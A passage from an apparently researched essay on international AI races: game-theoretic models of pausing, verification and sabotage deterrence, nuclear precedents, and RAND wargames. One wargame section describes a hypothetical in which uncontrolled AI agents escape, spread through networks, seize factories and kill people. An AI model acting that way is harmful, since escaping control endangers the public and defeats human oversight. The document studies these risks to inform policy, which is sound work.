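| Risk of losing control (p) | Trust required if D is 9 times W | Trust required if D is 99 times W |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | No amount is enough | 19% |
| 15% | 63% | 6% |
| 20% | 44% | 4% |
| 30% | 26% | 2% |

With the smaller catastrophe, a side that thinks its rival is equally likely to pause or race will pause once p exceeds about 18 percent. A higher risk can therefore partly make up for a lack of trust, but when the risk is only a little above 10 percent, a side will pause only if it is nearly certain that its rival will too.

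The trust a side needs before agreeing to a pause also depends on the value of losing, although that value does not affect whether a side breaks a pause it trusts. At a risk of 20 percent, the trust required rises from 44 to 62 percent if losing is three times as bad as winning is good. It falls to 29 percent if the loser ends up no worse off than if nobody had built. Hunter Ash's fear of secret building is therefore a reason to demand better verification before agreeing to a pause.

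### When only one side is worried

Suppose one side puts the risk at 5 percent and the other at 30 percent, where winning is worth 100 and a catastrophe is a loss of 900. The first side's estimate is below the 10 percent threshold, so it builds regardless of what its rival does.

The worried side would pause if it saw at least a 26 percent chance that its rival would pause too. Once it knows its rival's estimate of the risk, it sees no chance of that, so it also builds, because it values building at −270 and staying out at −340.

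Learning a rival's view can therefore end a pause as well as start one. If the worried side had known nothing about its rival's view and guessed a 40 percent chance that the rival would pause, it would have paused too. To get a mutual pause, it has to raise its rival's estimate of the risk above 10 percent. Even a rival that came to put the risk at 15 percent would pause only if it were at least 63 percent confident that the worried side would keep its word.

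A side might also be tempted to race because it knows its rival is careful. This does not happen in the LessWrong post's game, where a rival's pause always makes building less attractive. It would happen in a game of chicken, in which each side wants to do the opposite of the other. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the conditions for this in their model are unrealistic for AGI, but they assume that one accelerating country creates as much danger as two.

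In the earlier example from the model, accelerating improves a country's prospects by 16. If the shared cost is 10 when one country accelerates and 30 when both do, accelerating raises a country's payoff from 60 to 66 when its rival holds back, but lowers it from 34 to 30 when its rival also accelerates. Each country now wants to be the only one that accelerates, and a country known to fear catastrophe can expect its rival to take advantage. Both would then have a reason to appear less worried than they are.

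### Private concern and common knowledge

Suppose both sides put the risk at 20 percent, and at that level each will pause only if it is at least 44 percent confident that the other will too. Each thinks there is only a 40 percent chance that the other is worried, and expects an unworried rival to build. So both build, although each would have preferred that both pause.

Now suppose each side's spies discover that the other is worried, but neither side knows about the other's discovery. The first side reasons that its rival still sees at most a 40 percent chance of a pause and will therefore build. So the first side builds, and the second builds for the same reason, despite their shared awareness of the risk.

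Common knowledge would remove this obstacle, because each side would know that the other was worried, know that the other knew this, and so on. Unlike most secret intelligence, a joint public statement can help create common knowledge, because each side sees the other receive the same information. Even with common knowledge, a mutual race remains an equilibrium, so each side also needs a reason to expect the other to pause.

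Abraham and colleagues expect incentives to favour acceleration until the United States and China find ways to coordinate based on "a common knowledge of the global risks". They think the two countries would need ways to share information and verify each other's commitments, because in all their games a country wants to accelerate if it expects its rival to. This is a reasonable inference from their model, but they do not derive it. They assume that both countries have the same information and perceive the risk in the same way, and they leave differing perceptions to future work. Roussel and colleagues likewise only conjecture that a moratorium would depend on how bad each side believes losing control would be and what it can learn about the other's beliefs.

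Abraham and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention as an example of rivals restraining themselves because they recognised a shared danger, but it is a better example of why verification matters. The Soviet Union joined the convention but kept a large biological weapons programme, much of it in closed cities that did not appear on most maps.

### The saviour premium

Rivals can agree that AI is dangerous and still disagree about whose AI is more dangerous. Tan shows that a state that thinks its own system is safer has an extra reason to deploy first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". Its size is

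D × (the state's own chance of alignment − its rival's chance of alignment)

Suppose that deploying costs 1, a catastrophe costs 10 and the loser gets none of the prize. If a state thinks that both systems have a 60 percent chance of being aligned, it deploys once an aligned system would be worth more than 1.67. If it thinks that its rival's system has only a 50 percent chance, the saviour premium is 10 × 0.1, or 1. This equals the cost of deploying, so the trigger falls from 1.67 to 0, and the state would deploy a system with almost no value to stop its rival from deploying a more dangerous one.

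In Tan's original model, the size of the catastrophe, D, cancelled out. Here the premium grows with D, so a larger catastrophe makes the state deploy sooner, and the state that fears catastrophe most may be in the greatest hurry to deploy.

Tan again assumes that the rival is certain to deploy if the state waits. The next table drops that assumption but keeps the same chances of alignment. It assumes that if the rival does not deploy, nobody does.

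| Chance that the rival deploys anyway | Trigger if D = 10 | Trigger if D = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | Below 0 |
| 90% | 0.8 | Below 0 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 4.2 | 26.7 |

A greater fear of catastrophe makes this state speed up only if it thinks its rival is more than 80 percent likely to deploy anyway. Below that cutoff, greater fear makes it slow down. The cutoff is the state's own risk of misalignment divided by its rival's, here 40 percent divided by 50 percent. If the state thought its rival's system was almost sure to be misaligned, the cutoff would be only a little above 40 percent.

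A state that is safer than its rival reduces the danger by going first, if the rival would otherwise have deployed at the same time. But both sides may think they are the safer one, and at least one must be wrong. Rushing also leaves less time for the research that makes a system safer. In Tan's model, the chance of alignment after a period τ of safety research is 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the rate of learning. A state that would have reached a 60 percent chance but deploys in half the time reaches only about 37 percent, which is lower than the chance of the rival it wanted to forestall.

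Talks that only convince both sides that the technology is dangerous could therefore increase the pressure to go first. They would be more useful if each side could also see how careful the other was, because the premium disappears when both expect the same chance of alignment.

### A reason to attack

A state that thinks its rival is careless might try to stop the rival's project instead of trying to finish first. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that such a project threatens other states with domination if its owner keeps control of the AI and with catastrophe if it does not. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's summary of the argument, rivals would probably threaten or carry out sabotage in response.

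The next table uses numbers from the LessWrong post's game to show how the risk affects both motives. In it, a successful attack means that nobody builds, and the figures don't subtract anything for the attack itself.

| Risk of losing control (p) | Value of building alone | Value of stopping a rival, for a state that could join the race | Value of stopping a rival, for a state that could not |
|---|---|---|---|
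| 5% | 50 | 45 | 140 |
| 20% | −100 | 180 | 260 |
| 30% | −200 | 270 | 340 |

As the risk rises, building AI alone becomes less attractive and stopping a rival becomes more valuable. If an attack and the retaliation that followed reduced a state's payoff by 150, a state that could join the race would attack at a risk of 20 percent but not at 5 percent. A state with no hope of competing has even more reason to attack, because its only alternative is to wait for defeat or catastrophe.

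Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the danger is greatest when AI systems do AI research without people. They expect such research to alarm even the allies of the country doing it, which would make little sense if the only danger were conquest.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states turn this motive for sabotage into a system of deterrence, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. States would make clear which kinds of development they would disrupt, starting with mild interference and escalating if a rival continued. In principle, this could restrain a side that doesn't fear its own technology. The unworried side in the earlier example gains 50 by building alone. If sabotage would leave it 100 worse off than if it had never started, a one-in-three chance of sabotage would cancel the expected gain.

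That calculation holds only if a state loses more from sabotage than from halting its own programme. Iskander Rehman and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that the two losses are about equal. If so, a determined state may as well continue its programme. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats of sabotage could still push it towards safer methods and force it to spend money on protection instead of research.

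A sabotage standoff also requires states to be able to observe each other's projects. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that the standoff is stable only if projects are easy to disrupt as well as visible. Security would have to be strong enough to keep the technology from terrorists and other non-state groups, yet weak enough for rival states to get in. The standoff might fail if projects stopped needing huge data centres, as might the monitoring that Katzke and Futerman discuss.

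A state that expects an attack has a reason to hide its project, which gives its rival a reason to strike before the project is hidden. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could lead to early or mistaken attacks. They add that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. They blame these dangers on the race to superintelligence rather than on their proposal. They may be right, but a government persuaded of the risk of losing control could still become more dangerous to its rivals while becoming more cautious about its own systems.

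### What rivals know about each other's capabilities

A state that wants to know whether its rival will cut corners also has to judge how far ahead or behind the rival is. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study this problem with a more realistic version of the model in *Racing to the Precipice*. Two states again trade safety for performance, but the better performer no longer wins for certain. A state's chance of winning is

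1/(1 + e^(−m × lead))

A state's lead is the amount by which its capability minus its safety level exceeds the same figure for its rival. The parameter m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 55 percent chance of winning when m is 2, 65 percent when m is 6 and 88 percent when m is 20.

When both states know each other's capabilities, the effect on safety depends on how far apart they are. If they are far apart, neither gains much by cutting corners, so both can be careful. If they are close, each may give up a lot of safety for a small advantage. In the main example, when m is below about 6, a race with this shared knowledge is safer overall than one in which each state knows only its own capability. Above that value, shared knowledge usually makes the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information therefore applies mainly to races that a small lead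 can decide.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate these effects with four historical cases. The labels describe how much risk they think the lagging state took.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities private** | Low: South Africa's nuclear programme | High: long-range missiles in the 1950s |
| **Capabilities public** | High: the space race | Low: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

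In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The Soviet Union hoped that the United States would conclude it was hopelessly behind and give up. But Khrushchev offered no proof, and the US Air Force privately expected hundreds of Soviet missiles by 1959. The United States responded with a rapid buildup. By the time it learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles, it had 40.

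Emery-Xu and colleagues think that credible information might have prevented this race. But by their own figures, the United States went from 40 missiles to more than 1,000 in the four years after it discovered that it was ahead, which suggests that information would not have been enough. The other cases also fit a model of shared disaster only loosely. The space race, for example, was dangerous mainly to the people who flew in it.

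Emery-Xu and colleagues also let states differ in how bad they consider a disaster. A state becomes less careful when its rival minds disaster less, though it does not abandon safety altogether. Overall safety rises with how bad states consider a disaster on average. Persuading one side to worry more therefore raises safety in this model, whereas in Polborn's it achieves nothing if the other side remains reckless.

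Emery-Xu and colleagues recommend openness about capabilities in the early stages of a technology and think secrecy is safer near the end, when races are more decisive. Late secrecy is hard to reconcile with a verified pause. As superintelligence approaches, each side needs more assurance that the other has stopped, and inspectors who provide it may also reveal that the two are almost level in capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave it to future research to determine when states would choose to disclose their capabilities.

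### Whether a rival can believe a warning

Suppose a government warns its rival that superintelligence is too dangerous to build. If the rival believes the warning, it will pause; otherwise, both sides will build. A sincere government that puts the risk at 20 percent gains 180 if the warning works, because it gets 0 from a mutual pause instead of −180 from a race. A government that puts the risk at 5 percent and plans to build anyway gains 95, because it gets 50 from building alone instead of −45 from a race. Both have good reason to issue the same warning, so the rival learns very little from the warning alone.

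Actions can be more informative if they cost an insincere speaker more than a sincere one. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) analyses a related problem, in which a state wants to show that it would not use a decisive advantage in AI to violate another state's sovereignty. It considers four kinds of costly signal:

- **Tying hands:** the state will pay a price if it breaks its promise.
- **Sunk costs:** the state pays at the start, whatever it does later.
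- **Installment costs:** the state commits itself to paying over time.
- **Reducible costs:** the state pays at the start but can recover some of the cost later.

The first two could also make a warning more credible. In the example above, the sincere government would give up as much as 180 for a mutual pause, while the insincere one would give up no more than 95 to build alone. An irreversible sacrifice worth 120 would therefore show that the warning was sincere, but it would be very wasteful. A penalty of more than 50 for breaking the pause would be less wasteful. Either government would accept it and then keep the pause, so the rival would no longer need to know which one it was dealing with. Someone would still have to detect violations and collect the penalty.

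A sincere warning can also fail because it makes the prize look larger. A government that says its AI is becoming too powerful to control is also saying that its AI is becoming very powerful. Suppose the warning raises the rival's estimate of p from 5 to 15 percent but also raises its estimate of the prize from 100 to 200. If a catastrophe is a loss of 900, building alone still has an expected value of 35 for the rival, so it keeps building.

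The speaker's motives matter much less when the rival can check the evidence for itself. If a laboratory shows how its control methods failed and the rival's researchers reproduce the failure on their own systems, they do not have to trust the laboratory. But some failures may appear only in the most advanced systems. To demonstrate them, a developer might have to reveal how capable its systems are, which could lead a close rival to take less care.

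## Two nuclear precedents: atmospheric ignition and nuclear winter

Scientists have twice warned that nuclear weapons might destroy their owner along with everyone else. In 1942 physicists on the American bomb project feared that an atomic explosion could ignite the air. In 1983 another group calculated that smoke from burning cities could ruin harvests around the world, including the attacker's own.

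Atmospheric ignition has already come up in the debate about AI. In a comment on a July 2026 open letter about pacing AI development, Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, said that the Manhattan Project went ahead with its first test even though its scientists thought the air might ignite. Zhao feared that competition with China would lead to similar gambles. But the physicists had good reason to believe before the test that the air would not ignite.

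### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In the summer of 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer gathered a group of theorists at Berkeley to work out whether a fission bomb was possible. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), the group included Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski. In the traditional account, they settled the question quickly and spent the rest of the meeting on the hydrogen bomb, which would use the heat of a fission explosion to fuse deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Teller wondered whether the same heat could fuse the nitrogen in the air. The reaction could spread around the planet if it released energy faster than the hot air lost it.

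Bethe described what happened next in a 1991 interview, which appears in Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (2023). Oppenheimer called it a terrible possibility and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe did the calculation and found the reaction incredibly unlikely, which soon convinced Teller, and Oppenheimer when he returned. The visit to Compton more plausibly took place in 1942, because Bethe places the conversation at Berkeley and David Hawkins, who wrote the laboratory's official history in 1947, puts the question in the project's early period. The science writer Philip Ball dates the visit to July 1943, after the move to Los Alamos, in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

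The best-known calculation is in a report that Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote in August 1946, a year after the first test. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that hot air would lose, and they exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei fused whenever they collided hard enough, and that each fusion released as much energy as the most powerful reaction they thought likely. Hot air loses energy because its nuclei pass energy to electrons, which radiate it as light. Air is so transparent that most of this light escapes instead of keeping the air hot.

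The losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, but only by a factor of about 1.6 at the closest point, which was at tens of billions of degrees. The historian Alex Wellerstein, whose comments Horgan reprints, notes that the three physicists found this ratio uncomfortably low given the uncertainties. But no bomb they were considering could get that hot, and to ignite the atmosphere it would have had to heat a sphere of air about 57 metres in radius. They still recommended more work, because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

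A report from 1946 cannot show what the physicists knew in July 1945. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier one in 1943, which is still unpublished. Hawkins gives a more reassuring early result, that at more than 100 times the temperature of a fission bomb, the reaction fell short of sustaining itself by a factor of 60. In October 1945 Teller wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller was arguing that the hydrogen bomb was safe, so he had a motive to stress the contrast.

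In 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller asked another group to redo the analysis, and it reached essentially the same conclusion. In the 1970s, scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory found that even the oceans could not burn unless they held about 20 times as much deuterium as they do and someone set off a bomb vastly larger than any ever built.

### The odds Compton would accept

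In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck wrote in The American Weekly that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the earth had been more than "approximately three in one million". Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces the passage, in which Buck adds that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Horgan's retelling changes the number to one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

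No known calculation produced the probability attributed to Compton. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that the 1946 report contains no probability and no results from which to derive one. Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up, and that it was far too large. Ball wonders in *Nautilus* how much of Buck's interview took place, since many of its quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Kent still infers that Compton gave the figure, because he never tried to correct it, but this is weak evidence since Compton died in 1962.

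In his memoir, Compton writes that he and Oppenheimer agreed on a stricter condition, that nobody should make the bomb unless the calculations showed firmly that it could not explode the air or the sea.

If three in a million really was Compton's limit, though, it implies a very large discount for the risk of catastrophe. For an actor that expects to lose to a rival if it holds back, the break-even risk is (W − L)/(W + D), the gap between victory and defeat divided by the gap between victory and catastrophe. A limit of three in a million makes the second gap about 333,000 times as wide as the first, and defeat here meant Nazi rule. Buck's article attributes a similar view to Compton, that it was "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than risk ending mankind, which is the reverse of "Better dead than Red".

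A three-in-a-million risk of killing everyone meant about 7,000 expected deaths in a world of 2.3 billion people. Kent argues that applying the rules for radiation hazards consistently would limit such a risk to about one in a million billion per year, even if future generations counted for nothing.

People can accept loose limits on risk even without competition. Around 2000, physicists with no enemy to beat assessed whether a new collider at Brookhaven, an American laboratory, could destroy the Earth. They first described an upper bound of about one in 10,000 on the risk as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", and dropped the phrase only after Kent objected. They also had theoretical arguments that they thought ruled out the danger, and that may be why they were careless with the number. Kent wants society to agree on acceptable limits in advance, and wants experts with no stake in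 an experiment to take part in the debate.

### Who decided, and what the race changed

The physicists seem to have handled the question among themselves. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner who leaked the Pentagon Papers, says there is no evidence that they ever raised it with American civilian leaders. General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, had heard of it by the eve of the Trinity test in July 1945. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) describes Fermi jokingly taking bets on whether the test would destroy the world. Groves was annoyed at first, but later decided the talk had calmed people's nerves.

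It is unclear how much of this was a joke. According to notes of a talk by Ellsberg in Foresight Institute's *Nuclear Risks*, Fermi gave a 10 percent chance of a "miracle" that would burn the atmosphere. The notes also misdate the first atom bomb test to 1954, so they are a poor source for an exact figure. James Conant, a senior scientific administrator who watched the test, is a better source. The flash lasted so long that for a moment he thought the atmosphere really had ignited. Bethe, by contrast, told Horgan that the idea never crossed his mind at the test. Wellerstein suspects that by 1991 Bethe was tired of the subject and played down how much concern had remained in 1945. The physicists were probably confident, but not quite certain, that the atmosphere would not ignite.

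The race with Germany affected the decision to build the bomb. Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, finds it difficult to imagine the United States investing so much without credible reports of a German uranium project. Ball writes that Compton and Oppenheimer felt they had to continue because of Germany while they tried to quantify the danger. Ellsberg told The Real News Network that the belief that Germany was ahead drove out almost all moral considerations. Bethe thought the hydrogen bomb was terrible but worked on it because he assumed that German scientists had had the same idea.

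Pressing ahead in 1942, however, carried no risk of ignition until the first explosion in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. Officials hurried that test because they wanted President Truman to know whether the bomb worked before he met Stalin at Potsdam. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, had left Los Alamos after learning that Germany had no bomb programme. The project had begun as a race with Germany, but most of the physicists stayed, and Ellsberg says they worked harder after Germany's defeat.

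In Germany, a cruder version of the fear reached Hitler. In 1942 the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue without limit, and got no clear answer. Speer recalled in a memoir that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the thought of ruling a glowing star. In another interview with The Real News Network, Ellsberg treats this as the reason Hitler gave up on building the bomb. Ball's explanation is more convincing: German scientists doubted that they could build one in time to affect the war. Neither side knew about the other's worry, so we cannot learn from this case what they would have done if they had known.

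The atmospheric ignition episode also can't show how much risk a racer will tolerate, because a calculation had brought p close to zero before anyone had to choose. That calculation depended on electrical forces between nuclei, which physicists understood very well. Nobody can yet calculate the risk of losing control of a superintelligence this way. The episode does show that scientists in a wartime race took a doomsday scenario seriously enough to check it, and were apparently willing to stop if the check went badly.

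The ignition case also shows how little an outsider could verify. In March 1946 the physicist Percy Bridgman worried that an underwater test might ignite the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but wrote to Bethe that the argument for running "even the slightest risk" of such a catastrophe looked very weak. Bridgman was more afraid that the public would turn against science if it later learned that scientists had been cavalier.

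### A first strike that ruins the attacker

Smoke from burning cities could cause a nuclear winter if its soot rose above the rain clouds and blocked sunlight for a long time. Paul Crutzen and John Birks drew attention to this smoke in 1982. In December 1983, Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan estimated in *Science* that a war of several thousand megatons could cool land areas to between −15 and −25 °C. Even 100 megatons might have a large effect if the bombs fell on cities.

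Sagan argued in Foreign Affairs that a first strike might be suicidal even if it destroyed every enemy weapon, because the smoke would spread over the attacker's own country. He put the threshold for a climatic catastrophe very roughly at 500 to 2,000 warheads, and wanted both superpowers to cut their arsenals below it.

To see when this should matter to a rational attacker, suppose that a strike that prevents retaliation is worth 100, retaliation subtracts 1,000, and holding fire is worth zero. The table gives the expected value of striking for different amounts of climate damage to the attacker.

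| Chance that the strike prevents retaliation | No climate damage | Damage of 50 | Damage of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −450 | −500 | −600 |
| 95% | 45 | −5 | −105 |
| 100% | 100 | 50 | −50 |

Climate damage changes the decision to attack only when the attacker is almost sure of disarming its enemy. Neither superpower could be sure of that while the other had missile submarines at sea. A government could therefore fully accept the nuclear winter theory and still act as it had before, which makes the theory's influence very hard to detect.

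Scientists have disputed the size of the damage ever since. The 1983 model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and left out winds and the warmth of the oceans. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and reported in 1986 that the cooling would be milder and shorter, more like a nuclear autumn. They thought a global apocalypse very improbable, but still warned of famine far from the fighting. Critics gained another argument in 1991, when smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells stayed too low to have the wide effects Sagan had feared. Defenders of the theory answer that a burning city could release far more heat than an oil well and push its smoke much higher.

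The climate damage also depends on the target. The Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency sponsored *Nuclear Winter Source-Term Studies*, which includes a volume on how nuclear weapons would ignite the vegetation around missile silos. A disarming strike would aim at those silos, and burning grass makes less soot than a burning city. An attacker who could spare the cities might therefore expect less climate damage than Sagan's argument implies.

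Alan Robock, Toon and their colleagues revived the theory in the 2000s with modern climate models. In these models, sunlight heats the soot, which rises into the stratosphere and stays there for years. In a 2012 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Robock and Toon argued that an American or Russian attack could be suicidal even after the cuts required by New START, the arms treaty then in force. They called this "self-assured destruction". They also calculated that a war between India and Pakistan, with 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs on each side, could make the world colder than during the Little Ice Age.

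In 2022 Lili Xia, Robock and others estimated that more than five billion people could starve after a war between the United States and Russia. But in 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos had simulated the fires from a war between India and Pakistan and found that too little soot would reach the stratosphere to cause a nuclear winter. Robock and Toon replied that the simulation had assumed too little fuel on the ground to start a firestorm. Nobody can settle the dispute with a test, so D has stayed uncertain for four decades.

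### Whether the warning changed policy

Mikhail Gorbachev gave the strongest testimony that nuclear winter research influenced Soviet decisions. In a 2000 interview, he said that models by Russian and American scientists had shown how destructive a nuclear winter would be, and called that knowledge "a great stimulus" to act. Soviet scientists had run their own climate models, so he did not have to rely on an American warning. But he said this more than a decade after the decisions, and the Soviet Union's economic troubles, the Chernobyl accident and his wish for better relations with the West also gave him reasons to act.

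In a 1985 interview with the New York Times, Ronald Reagan compared nuclear winter with a volcanic eruption that had brought snow in July, and took it to mean that a nuclear war might have no winner. The science gave him another reason for a view he already held. In April 1982, before the 1983 study appeared, he had said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

In a March 1985 report to Congress, the Pentagon accepted that nuclear winter was possible and concluded that the danger strengthened the case for what it was already doing, including missile defence and modernising its weapons. American planners had also long left fire out of their estimates of bomb damage because they thought it too hard to predict, as Lynn Eden documented in a 2004 book. Those estimates therefore also left out the smoke that could cause a nuclear winter.

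The world's nuclear stockpile peaked in 1986 and then fell steeply, which fits the idea that the warning had some effect. But if fear of nuclear winter had been driving the cuts, Sagan's threshold would have been an obvious target, and START, the treaty that the two superpowers signed in 1991, allowed each of them 6,000 warheads under its counting rules, three times the top of Sagan's range. In *Omnicide*, an extract from his book *The Doomsday Machine*, Ellsberg argues that the United States and Russia each still have "an actual Doomsday Machine".

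Governments could keep such arsenals without denying the theory, because nuclear winter would follow from firing the weapons, not from building them. A state can benefit for decades from the threat of a bomb it never uses. It has reason to discount the value of a first strike, but much less reason to discount the value of having the weapons. Critics of an AI race fear a system that could escape control before its owner decided to use it against anyone, so the discount would have to apply to building the system.

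## Exercises and surveys: how people weigh the risk when asked

Records of past decisions rarely show how officials weighed the danger of a technology against the danger of a rival having it. For AI, researchers have tried to find out directly by putting officials and analysts through invented crises and paying volunteers to race each other in experiments. Pollsters have also questioned AI researchers and the public.

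### A Chinese moonshot and an American claim

RAND runs two-hour exercises called Day After AGI, each for 10 to 16 players. In the two scenarios described here, the players act as senior US officials at a National Security Council meeting. A facilitator plays the national security adviser, and the group has to recommend a course of action to the president.

In the Two Moonshots scenario, US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second half, a leading American company says it has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI, and asks for direct government support.

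RAND ran this scenario six times, with 60 to 96 players in total if the groups were the usual size. It chooses players for their careers, institutional experience and knowledge. Girven, who works on the exercises at RAND, describes the players across the whole series as policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. RAND had run 52 sessions across nine scenarios around the time it published its first results.

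The players disagreed about what the president should do, which Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, attribute to how the players weighed threats to humanity against falling behind China. Players who thought falling behind mattered more wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Players who stressed safety were willing to give up some advantage over China to reach an understanding with it.

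Players who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to cut short its usual procedures. Players' views on that advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more likely.

The players weighed roughly the quantities used in the formal models. In RAND's own game model, a country holds back when the shared harm from accelerating exceeds what it gains by going first. The players put no numbers on the harm or the gain, but some discounted the value of winning, and doing so changed their advice.

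Cause is harder to establish because nobody assigned the players their beliefs at random. A player who already distrusted China might have favoured acceleration first and played down the danger afterwards, so the result doesn't show that an official who came to fear AI would change course.

The players who stressed safety wanted a deal with China, which is much easier to recommend than stopping alone. Everyone in the room was on the American side, so no Chinese team could reject the deal or break it. When players discussed what was holding American companies back, they often proposed more investment and looser energy regulation, both of which would speed up the race. They also saw ways to give laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data, which would have the same effect.

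Players also had to judge whether China could meet its timetable and whether the American company had built AGI. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether a first-mover advantage would last. They could not know this during the exercise, so they were in effect choosing a policy without knowing the size of W.

### When the AI has already escaped

RAND ran another scenario, Robot Insurgency, four times starting in the spring of 2025. It begins with a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, which kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, with no known motive.

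Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, give a breakdown of the 50 players.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former top officials | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

Before players knew who had launched the attack, they found that their best options were incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt any Chinese move elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the agents spread further.

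Once the players knew that AI agents were responsible, all four groups said cooperation with other countries, including China, was vital. They wanted a back channel to Beijing on rogue AI to be set up well before any crisis. The groups agreed even though their members were very different. Run 4 consisted entirely of current and former officials, while junior analysts made up three quarters of run 3.

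Even so, it shows little about whether fear of losing control would restrain a race. By that point in the scenario, control is already lost, so there is no prize left to compete for and the United States gives up little by helping China contain the agents. A government deciding whether to build a system with a 10 percent risk of escape still has a 90 percent chance of keeping control, and must weigh that against the danger.

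The players did not trust China, even against a common enemy, and asked for ways to deter it and other states from exploiting the chaos. In every run, at least some players also argued that the United States would need AI to defend against AI-enabled attacks, and they wanted plans to develop such defences quickly. A disaster like this could therefore lead governments to cooperate on containment while still competing to build better systems.

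Smith and colleagues report that in the first half of the exercise, uncertainty about further attacks pushed players towards more aggressive responses. If a real system escaped and its victims blamed a rival state, the escape could start a war before anyone recognised it as an accident. The players' answer was to invest in ways to trace an attack to its source quickly.

### Games with rival teams

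Unlike the RAND exercises, Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI, has players on the other side. Teams represent competing governments and technology companies, such as the United States, China, Google or Tencent, in conditions that resemble a race to advanced AI. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on the experience of people who facilitated 43 games over four years. They conclude that races are destabilising, that international cooperation is crucial to avoiding catastrophe, and that the interests of companies and their governments are hard to reconcile.

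*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) describes early AI role-play games in which players reached agreements more easily when they recognised a common threat, began cooperating early, or were already inclined to cooperate. Once a common threat had emerged, players sometimes forgave each other's espionage, sabotage, tariffs and poaching of staff.

This fits the idea that rivals who know they face the same danger will hold back. But it is an impression from a small number of early games, and nobody varied the threat while keeping everything else the same. The rules also matter a great deal, because often the players could all get a good outcome only by cooperating on safety. A team that learned to cooperate may simply have learned how the game worked. One purpose of Intelligence Rising is to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, and its designers and facilitators have a large influence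 on how dangerous the AI is in the game, while real governments have no facilitator to tell them how dangerous it is.

### Paying people to race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han varied the risk to see whether people would behave differently. They used the game described earlier, in which two companies choose safe or unsafe development in each round. They recruited participants online and paired them at random. Each pair played at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The winner's prize of 100 points was worth £2.

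The researchers set the maximum risk of a setback at 10, 60 or 90 percent. A participant who always chose unsafe development faced the full maximum, and one who did so half the time faced half of it. A winner who suffered a setback lost everything earned in the race. The main analysis covers the choices of 338 people from the second round on. The last two columns of the table give the expected payoffs for two players who always make the same choice.

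| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices | Payoff if both are always safe | Payoff if both are always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 59 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 56% | 59 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 56% | 59 | 6.8 |

Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent cut the expected payoff from a reckless race by three quarters but had almost no effect on behaviour. Before the experiment, the researchers had predicted that the higher risk would make people more careful. Willingness to take risks with money, measured in a separate task, did not predict unsafe choices either.

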